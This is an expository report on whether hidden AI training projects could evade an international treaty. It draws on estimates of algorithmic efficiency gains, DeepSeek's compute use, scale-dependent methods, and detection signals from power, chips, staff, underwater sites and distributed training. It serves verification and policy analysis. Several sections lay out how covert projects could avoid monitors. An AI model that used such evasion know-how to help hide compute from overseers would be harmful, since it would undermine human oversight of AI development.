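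Distillation makes efficiency look better than it is, because researchers normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^26 FLOP and uses its outputs to train a small one with 10^24. If the small model is nearly as good, the compute requirement appears to have fallen a hundredfold, although producing the small model took 1.01×10^26 FLOP in total. In an early example, researchers distilled the language model BERT into DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed 3% of the original training compute.

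It isn't clear how much distillation contributes to the yearly rates. When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, their estimate fell from about 6x to about 5x. If distillation were the main source of apparent progress, the estimate should have risen. But companies often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the estimate meant to exclude distilled models probably included some.

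The 2024 study left out post-training, so its 3x estimate is too low for anyone interested in all the ways to reach a capability. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a gain of about 10x on science and mathematics tests, though this was a single jump and may not recur every year. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, so comparing training compute alone understates how much they need. MIRI considers this a minor problem for catastrophic risks, because using a model for a harmful task usually costs little compared with what a determined group could pay. MIRI's critic replied that the cost does matter for the most demanding tasks that models can do today.

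### Which rate applies to a hidden project

The catch-up rate applies to a hidden project that is trying to match an existing model. A project seeking a capability that nobody has reached has no model to copy and depends on progress at the frontier.

Even a project that is catching up might not match the measured rate. The developers in MIRI's data could hire from rivals, buy training data and use one another's models. A secret project could still read published research, but it would need very good researchers or spies to get the private methods that *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* describes as important. If it chose a weak team to avoid attention, it could lag well behind the most efficient companies.

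Access to a stronger model also affects how much compute a project needs. As long as commercial developers keep releasing better models, a hidden project could query them through ordinary accounts or download those with public weights. MIRI argues that catch-up estimates should therefore include distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs. But companies can restrict access, and MIRI mentions a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees from Claude. A company might also notice the large number of queries that distillation requires.

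Under a treaty that halts frontier training, the hidden project could still distil from old models. Barnett's version of such a treaty would let people keep using existing models that aren't catastrophically dangerous, and nobody could recall all the copies of models with public weights. Distillation would help the project reach the old frontier but not get far beyond it, because it mainly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities.

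For a skilled project that is copying a recent capability and has access to stronger models, the 10x and 20x estimates are probably better guides than 3x. Without that access, the rate would presumably be lower, perhaps 3x to 6x, but none of these studies followed a developer in that position.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek is the closest well-documented case of a small project catching up. It reported training V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s but slower connections between chips. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. At 40% utilisation, this is about 4×10^24 FLOP. On the assumptions used for the example project, the cluster would draw about 3 MW.

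Many news reports said V3 had cost less than $6 million. DeepSeek calculated $5.6 million by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The figure is useful for estimating how much compute the final run took, but a group that started with $6 million and no experience couldn't have built V3.

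R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with further training in reasoning. DeepSeek later said this further training used 512 H800s and cost $294,000. That figure excludes the cost of training V3. At the same rental price, it corresponds to about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5% of what V3 took.

Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on the comparison. The original GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and took about 2×10^25 FLOP, so V3 used about a fifth as much compute. At a rate of 3x a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen nearly sevenfold in that time. Although V3 was clearly better than GPT-4, this comparison doesn't imply an unusually fast rate.

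V3 looks much more exceptional beside Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released only five months earlier using about ten times as much compute. A tenfold fall in five months would be about 250x a year, higher than any of the main estimates. But Llama 3.1 405B is one of the two models that MIRI's critic described as inefficient, so the gap may be due more to Meta's methods than to the general trend. Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly what one should expect from the steady fall in costs. He runs a competing company, but the comparison with GPT-4 supports his view.

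R1 came close to matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, soon after o1's release, but this is harder to compare with the trend because OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. Epoch AI finds R1's speed less mysterious if compute requirements fall severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek made heavy use of distillation. OpenAI had also already shown that training a model to reason worked. V3 and R1 are therefore good evidence that a capable company can follow the frontier closely with about 2,000 chips, but weak evidence that progress suddenly accelerated.

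### The estimates compared

The table converts each estimate to a yearly factor and a halving time. The intervals aren't directly comparable because some are statistical confidence intervals, some are the author's judgement, and others are the lowest and highest results.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Halving time | Interval (yearly factor) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7x | 16 months | none given | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 |
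| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | 2.5x | 9 months | 1.4x–8x (95%) | Compute for a fixed image-recognition performance |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | 8.4 months | 1.8x–6.3x (95%) | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6x | 4.6 months | 1x–50x (across model families) | Compute for a fixed combined benchmark score, without known distilled models |
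| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct check | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x–400x (across capability bands) | Compute that later models needed to match earlier ones |
| MIRI, 2025, median | 16x | 3 months | 2x–30,000x (across score levels) | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025, with distilled models |
| MIRI, 2025, weighted average | 60x | 2 months | as above | As above |
| MIRI, 2025, overall expectation | 20x | 2.8 months | 2x–200x (80%) | Judgement about catch-up progress over the following year |
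| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x–50x (80%) | Judgement about all training, including post-training |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026 | 3.2x | 7.1 months | 1.5x–6.8x (90%) | Price of running a model at a fixed science score, after subtracting cheaper hardware |

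## Whether a small project could make the same gains

Developers made most of the progress behind these rates while moving to ever larger clusters, so a hidden project with a fixed number of chips might progress more slowly. It might gain less from the same methods, because some save a lot of compute in big training runs but little in small ones. It might also find few new methods of its own if finding them requires big experiments.

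### Which gains grow with scale

Most of the estimates so far assume that a better method divides the compute requirement by the same number for every project. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets this number vary with the amount of compute. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, a new method needs C ÷ f(C), where f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. If f(C) rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent.

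They started with ablation experiments, in which they swapped one component at a time in a small modern transformer (3.6 million weights) for an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The newer way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, the better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) by 1.67, and the newer placement of the normalisation step by 1.87. Other changes each cut it by a factor of less than 1.2.

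These gains also overlapped. Switching from the LSTM (long short-term memory, the main kind of language model before the transformer) to the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted this formula to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

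No amount of compute reduces the loss below 1.9. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times as much compute removed 19% of the transformer's loss above 1.9 and 14% of the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A transformer without four of the later improvements scaled almost as well as the modern one, which suggests that those improvements help about equally at every scale.

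Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend lines to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text cuts it by 3.7, and everything else they counted cuts it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The first two gains grow with the amount of compute and make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the progress, but they warned that this might be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

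At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut compute requirements by only about 20x, less than the 32x gain expected from Moore's law over the same period.

### A method that saves 1.8x at 10^21 FLOP and 46x at 10^25

A better balance between model size and training text is an example of a gain that can grow. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training text about equally, which became known as Chinchilla scaling.

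Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the saving, on the assumption that the 2022 scaling law is correct:

saving = 1.85×10^(−20) × C × (28,738 ÷ C^0.2482 + 20.337 ÷ C^0.0756)^6.512

C is the compute of a run that follows the 2020 rule. The table applies the formula to two such runs.

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Compute under the 2020 rule | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Weights | 7.7 billion | 6.4 trillion |
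| Training text | 22 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Compute for the same loss under the 2022 rule | 5.4×10^20 FLOP | 2.2×10^23 FLOP |
| Saving | 1.8x | 46x |

The large run's balance between model size and training text is very lopsided. A model with 21 billion weights, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens of text, would do equally well. The small run is only somewhat lopsided, so applying the 2022 rule would improve it less.

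A small hidden project could also benefit from the large saving, which is a problem for a government trying to find it. On the assumptions used for the example project, the run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, while its replacement would occupy only 63 for the same period. A group with 63 chips could therefore match the larger project's old result. The saving depends on the size of the run that a hidden project wants to match, which may be much larger than any run the project could carry out itself.

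### Layer normalisation and multi-query attention

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes compute-independent innovations, which help about equally at any scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until a developer has a lot of compute.

Layer normalisation is one of their compute-independent examples. It rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread for each input, which makes training smoother. In the 2016 paper that introduced it, an LSTM with layer normalisation needed about 60% as many training steps as one without it, a 1.67x saving.

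Multi-query attention is one of their compute-dependent examples. A transformer has many "attention heads", which look up relevant earlier words, and each head normally stores its own data about the text. Multi-query attention saves memory by having the heads share one set of data. This saving matters more as models get larger and documents get longer.

Sanderson and colleagues tested both in models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. Values below 1 mean the model needed more compute than the baseline.

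| Innovation | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention (each word consults only some earlier words) | 0.52x | 0.96x |

This evidence only weakly supports the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. The larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the team stopped training well before the models had finished improving. The compute-dependent methods hurt performance less in the larger model but never beat the baseline, and the gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank.

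Multi-query attention is also a slightly odd example, because it mainly speeds up a finished model. In the original tests, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 but left the training time almost unchanged. It would still help a hidden project, because a few chips could run many more copies of a model.

### Doubts about the evidence on scale

The largest LSTM runs in the MIT study used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 result extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence might change with scale. The total saving is also very sensitive to the gap between the exponents. If the gap were 25% narrower or wider, the saving would be anywhere from 485x to nearly 36,000x, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent years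 learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so well-tuned LSTMs might do better than the ones in the study.

The MIT study covers few innovations and none from after 2023. It assumes a constant 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later work that puts this gain at 7x for 10^22 FLOP, or 20x for 10^20, and finds it keeps growing with compute. The two figures conflict, but both suggest the MIT study understates scale dependence. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works poorly in small models, though nobody has measured how its benefit changes with compute.

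Better data may instead favor small projects. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, better data reduced the compute needed by 12x, better designs by 3.7x, and both together by about 15x, or 1.57x a year. A small project can download the same collections, and careful selection may help it more than it helps a large project. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one needs so much text that strict filtering can leave it short. But the experiment used fairly easy multiple-choice tests and did not examine AI-written text.

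Epoch AI adds that models improved a lot over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can probably explain this improvement, which is hard to attribute to scale-dependent methods.

### How small is too small?

Even a project considered small in this debate would use far more compute than these experiments did. In 100 days, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s performs about 260 times the 1.3×10^22 FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate their total saving. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would perform about four times 1.3×10^22 FLOP in the same period. Either cluster is big enough to benefit fully from the transformer.

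In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI on the Sanderson study, Josephson (2025) says that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations were compute-dependent. DeepSeek still benefited from them using about 2,000 chips.

Scale dependence is less of a problem for MIRI's catch-up estimates than for the 2024 estimate of 2.7x a year, which relies on extrapolating older methods. If a later model matched an earlier one with a tenth of the compute, its methods worked at that smaller scale, though this doesn't show that they would work on a single GPU.

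The past rate is also a poor guide to the future because it depends on which method researchers use as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute. The developer's efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. A hidden project trying to match a recent transformer gains nothing from the growing advantage over LSTMs.

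### How much compute discovery takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to build Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the total speed of the researchers' chips.

The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP on eight chips from 2016. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in 28 hours. The largest scale-dependent gain of the past decade therefore came from an idea that researchers could test with little compute, and its advantage was already visible at that scale. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the smaller transformer in that paper matched the best earlier English-to-French system with about a twentieth of the compute.

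Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute. Most of these do the same mathematics faster, so researchers don't have to train a model to find out whether the result is as good. Testing them may still require many chips. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's data over many processors, is in this group, but its developers tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

The compute requirements are growing, though. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, total compute rose 2.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and hardware speed rose 2.1x a year. Chips get cheaper by only 1.3x a year, so researchers have been spending more on experiments.

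Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

His method has some errors that overstate what a small project could achieve and others that understate it. He counts only published successes, so he misses failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the private research of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers under a cap would plan their experiments more carefully, use their chips for longer and look for ideas that take little compute to test. The half of the successes that exceeded the cap might still have happened under it, but later.

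The catalogue also counts every innovation equally, which matters if the few that required a lot of compute also save the most. Josephson argues that the biggest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The transformer is a strong counterexample on development, because its experiments used little compute, but his argument about validation is stronger. An innovation that makes a small model worse, as multi-query attention did, may look like a failure in a small test. Small experiments can also support the wrong rule. Later researchers attributed the error in the 2020 scaling rule partly to the small models used to derive it.

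According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from a series of small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Experiments of that size favour large companies over university groups, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could run several at once.

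### Borrowed methods

A hidden project doesn't have to make its own discoveries if others publish theirs. Every innovation in Barnett's catalogue comes from a published paper. DeepSeek, a capable developer with limited hardware, developed only five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3, and he thinks even this may overstate its share because companies tend to cite their own work.

A hidden project that uses published or stolen methods can also skip much of the validation. If a large company adopts a method for its best model, the project can infer that the method works at scale without testing it. Stolen methods are more useful because they can include a list of failed ideas and the settings that made a run succeed. Those settings can matter a great deal, and Gundlach and colleagues, for example, found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with one older optimiser unless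 they fed it text in small batches.

A halt to frontier development would leave the hidden project with few new methods to borrow. The project may still gain more from existing methods, since Forethought notes that a scale-dependent method becomes more valuable as its user gets more compute. A project that slowly acquires chips could therefore become more efficient for a while without new methods.

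### When AI systems do the research

Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could drive "rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone". A hidden project with such a model could use it to replace the published research it could no longer access, and would need only enough chips to run the model.

A small project could most plausibly use "inference alone" to find innovations like the nine that needed almost no training. For example, an AI system can rewrite a calculation to run faster and then check that the answer is unchanged. Testing most other ideas requires training at least a small model.

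The size of the experiments determines how much this limits a hidden project. Suppose the project has 1,000 H100s and uses half to run AI researchers and half for experiments. It could run 62 experiments at once on eight H100s each, and each could repeat the computation in the original transformer paper in about three and a half hours. If many good ideas could still be tested with that little compute, a lack of experiments would hardly hold the project back.

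But if Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs significant compute will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. The hidden project would then need its entire cluster for 29 days to develop one such innovation. It could develop about twelve a year, but would have no compute left to run the AI researchers. AI systems might choose better experiments or stop bad ones earlier, but a large project with equally good systems could test far more ideas.

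Much of the evidence from 2026 on this question is indirect. In *TasteVal*, AI systems made better research decisions when they used more inference, which gives Barnett's concern some support. The Dwarkesh Podcast study mentions an argument by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could find better training data by testing many selections. Since better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 in runs of only 10^19 FLOP, finding it may be the easiest kind of progress for a small project to automate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly expects data shortages to slow an AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

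Epoch AI is less sure. If the largest gains appear only with more training compute, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips may soon run short of large gains. Epoch AI finds this argument suggestive but the evidence shaky, and it sees plausible ways around the problem. None of these works measures how much AI systems have sped up the discovery of new training methods, so they can't show whether experiments or ideas now limit that discovery more.

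### Consequences for small and large projects

Compute requirements fall more slowly at small scales, which makes the smallest projects less threatening. Using an earlier version of the MIT figures, Forethought estimated that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the requirement halved about every 13 months (1.9x a year) instead of every seven. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment gives 1.57x a year at a similar scale. The table shows how long it would take before each of three clusters could complete the example run of 5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

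| Cluster | 3x a year | 1.9x a year | 1.57x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 4.5 years | 7.8 years | 11 years |
| 16 H100s | 8.3 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 1 H100 | 10.8 years | 19 years | 26 years |

The slower rates come from experiments on tiny models, so they probably understate what 1,000 chips could do. They are more relevant to the bottom row, where the requirement would have to keep falling at scales closer to those experiments. Barnett's scenario of a dangerous model trained on a single gaming GPU therefore looks considerably further away than one trained on a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips.

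The resources needed for discovery affect a hidden project mainly when it can't use other developers' discoveries. While large companies keep publishing their methods, or fail to keep them secret, the project can improve at roughly the catch-up rate. During a halt, it would have to rely on its own experiments and would probably improve much more slowly than that unless it had AI systems that were good at research.

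A large project gets the full gain from methods that improve with scale, and it can run the experiments that reveal them. It also has more to lose from a cap on training, which would stop the growth in compute that has made its methods look steadily better. Forethought therefore thinks a hard cap would hold for longer than earlier estimates implied. Each increase in compute also makes a good scale-dependent method more obvious, and today even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so Forethought is more sceptical of plans that let training runs grow while trying to hold back new algorithms.

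## How small an AI project can be and still be detected

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips may gain less from better algorithms than a large project does. It threatens a treaty or a system of deterrence only if monitors can't find it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, among sites nobody is trying to hide, the smallest that can be reliably detected is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. The example project would shrink to that size in 2.4 years if compute requirements fell 3x a year, and in eight months if they fell 60x a year.

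That limit is based mainly on satellite images, but monitors have other sources. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) analyse more than 20 ways of checking that states follow rules on AI. They point out that a violator will pick the check that is easiest to evade, so an agreement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. They consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their conclusions may not apply to a cluster of 100 chips.

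Signals that depend on a cluster's electricity use weaken quickly as the cluster shrinks. Chip records and reports from people who work on the project are less affected.

### Signals that depend on power

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so analysts who search satellite images look mostly for cooling equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per chip. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of cooling towers stands out beside a building that small, because in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container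 with air conditioning like that on 43% of American commercial buildings, so analysts have nothing distinctive to look for.

The 10 MW limit comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the method's true limit could be well below 10 MW.

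Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they also photograph only the outside of a building and need access to the other state's airspace. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check alongside other methods, because company publications alone are not reliable enough. Baker and colleagues also consider satellite and infrared images only a supplement, useful mostly for choosing which sites to inspect.

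Electricity records offer another clue. A data centre draws nearly constant power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW, but it couldn't tell from the load alone that the customer was training AI. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners have similar patterns. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, the power draw of a 100-chip cluster. Checking every data centre above 0.1 MW would produce 500 to 1,500 false alarms at the invented 5% false alarm rate used earlier for a rival's analysts.

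Combining satellite images with electricity records reduces false alarms because they measure different things. If each method wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, independently of the other, both would flag only 0.25%, or about one site in a list of 500. But if each method caught 90% of real projects, requiring both flags would catch only 81%. Electricity records also require a utility's cooperation, which a rival state could refuse, and they don't cover power that a site generates for itself.

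Suppliers of data-centre equipment can also help detect AI projects, since Baker and colleagues note that data centres use many specialised components besides AI chips. This signal probably also weakens as projects get smaller. The kind of cooling tower that large sites use makes economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and orders for smaller equipment would look like orders from a hotel.

### Signals that depend on chips

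Data centres used more than 80% of their electricity in 2024 for purposes other than AI, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. A search for data centres would therefore turn up mostly irrelevant ones. A search for AI chips starts from a much shorter list of places, because fewer than 20 factories make them.

The rest of the AI chip supply chain is just as concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They find no cluster size at which this approach stops working, although stealing a few chips is easier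 than stealing many. A secret factory for frontier AI chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. The size of a hidden cluster does affect how many chips they have to check. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Each chip the inspectors ask to see has a 1% chance of being one of the missing ones, so:

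chance of discovery = 1 − 0.99^(number of chips checked)

The inspectors would have a 95% chance of discovering the problem after checking about 300 chips. If 10,000 chips were missing, they would need to check only about 30, and if 100 were missing, about 3,000. This assumes that they can identify each chip, so the company can't show them the same one twice. Inspectors can make up for a smaller hidden cluster by checking more chips, but taking more pictures doesn't help satellite analysts if the cluster isn't in a distinctive building.

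Inspectors can also visit a suspected site, where they would recognise 100 AI chips about as easily as 10,000, but it is hard to know which site to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, inspects some facilities during construction to make sure they contain no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues propose the same for data centres. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise also have to be near the site, so they can only confirm a suspicion.

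### Signals that depend on people

Baker and colleagues describe three methods that rely on a project's staff: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Under a whistleblower programme, staff would regularly meet inspectors in person, and could report violations anonymously and receive a reward. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts.

Frontier AI projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would notice a secret project, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, so a project not far above the smallest size satellites can detect can still employ hundreds of people.

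If each person who knows about a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 287 people would report it would be 94%. It would be 57% for 85 people, the number of core contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, and 18% for 20 people. The real chance is probably lower for a small group, because a government can choose the group's members for their loyalty. AI systems that do the work of engineers would further reduce the number of people needed, though somebody would still have to maintain the hardware.

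Espionage doesn't need the other state's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Barnett adds that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three methods works. A whistleblower programme is the easiest of their proposals to set up, but its success depends on the loyalty of people the monitors have never met.

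### Underwater data centres

Researchers have suggested that a state might evade an agreement by putting a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) assesses this for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW.

Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater cluster of 100,000 chips would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, covering 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. The underwater data centres built so far are far smaller. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the capsule contained no GPUs and drew only 0.24 MW. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centres,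 and its partly submerged site near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

Maintenance would be a much harder problem than power or cooling. Undersea cables already carry much more electricity than the project would need, and the sea would remove the heat. But Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging or cleaning a part by hand, which they couldn't do inside a sealed capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but the project would cost more and take longer.

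The study then considers three ways of finding such a site:

- Heat: In most open coastal water, the site would warm the surface by less than its natural variation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5°C. In a lake or sheltered inlet, 150 MW would warm it by about 0.7°C, and by up to 2.4°C in summer, when less of the water mixes. Thermal satellites could therefore help in calm, shallow water but probably not elsewhere.
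- Sound: Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. The study estimates that an underwater microphone could pick up the cluster from about 5 to 20 km away, depending on the seabed and the weather. Territorial waters extend 22 km from the coast, so the microphone would usually have to be inside them. Ships and wind farms make a similar hum, and monitors would probably need a sonar survey to be sure what they had heard.
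- Images: Neither cameras nor radar on satellites can see a capsule 35 metres down, but they can see it under construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills. About 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables that this project would need. Frequent repairs would also bring ships back to the site.

Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater project of this size is possible but unlikely. Monitors would have their best chance of finding it during construction or repairs, and a state that wanted to break an agreement would have easier options on land. They still recommend that intelligence agencies keep watching the technology.

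The study doesn't assess smaller projects, and its conclusion may be less reassuring for them. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would be interrupted about every two days instead of every half hour. It would also fit in a single capsule, which would be audible from only about a twentieth of the distance, according to the study's formula for sound.

### Distributed training

Distributed training can make a project harder to find even if it uses the same number of chips. Typically, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Monitors have to find several ordinary-looking sites and recognise that they are part of the same project.

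Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart cite public estimates that it used roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips, in 12 to 19 groups of 4,096. So distributed training works at frontier scale, at least for a company that has very fast links between its sites and no reason to hide them. Researchers have also found ways to manage with slower links. If the sites combine their results every 100 steps instead of after every step, they exchange about a hundredth as much data. But each site's copy of the model diverges from the others between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of compute. When Scher and Thiergart reviewed this work in November 2024, most of the progress was in small academic experiments.

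They don't know how much efficiency a large covert run would lose, but they give a 30% increase in cost as an example of what a determined state could easily afford. Algorithmic progress would soon make up for a loss of that size. If compute requirements fall 3x a year, a developer that needs 30% more compute has to wait about three months longer to train the same model with the same chips. At 60x a year, it has to wait about three weeks. Even if distributing the run doubled the compute needed, the wait at 3x a year would be less than eight months.

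With this 30% penalty, the example project would need about 190,000 H100s instead of 146,000. The table shows how many 5,000-chip sites it would occupy as requirements fall 3x a year, and the chance that monitors would find at least one site if they had a 10% chance of finding each. The 10% figure is invented.

| Time from now | Sites needed | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 38 | 98% |
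| 1 year | 13 | 75% |
| 2 years | 5 | 41% |
| 3 years | 2 | 19% |

Splitting a project across several sites gives monitors more chances to find part of it, but this advantage shrinks as better algorithms reduce the number of sites needed. When there are many sites, the table probably overstates the chance of detection, because a method that misses one small site is likely to miss similar ones for the same reason. However, finding one site might lead investigators to the rest through its staff or suppliers.

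MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that, with a treaty in force, a secret training network would need tens of thousands of separate installations. Technicians would have to visit each one, and the organisers could never be sure that they would all keep quiet. The argument is strong for a project as large as today's frontier runs, but it weakens as compute requirements fall, because the network then needs far fewer installations.

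Baker and colleagues expect decentralised training to undermine inspections that rely on first spotting a suspicious building. They think whistleblowers and chip tracking could still work, because even a decentralised project needs staff and chips. Barnett mentions that internet providers could also look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though he thinks competent adversaries might defeat this.

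### Chips that are already untracked

Tracking new chips doesn't reveal where the old ones are. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, it has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

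Monitors know even less about where the chips are. Epoch AI has identified sites that house about 15% of the total, though it looked only for facilities large and visible enough to verify from public sources. A government with access to company records could locate a much larger share.

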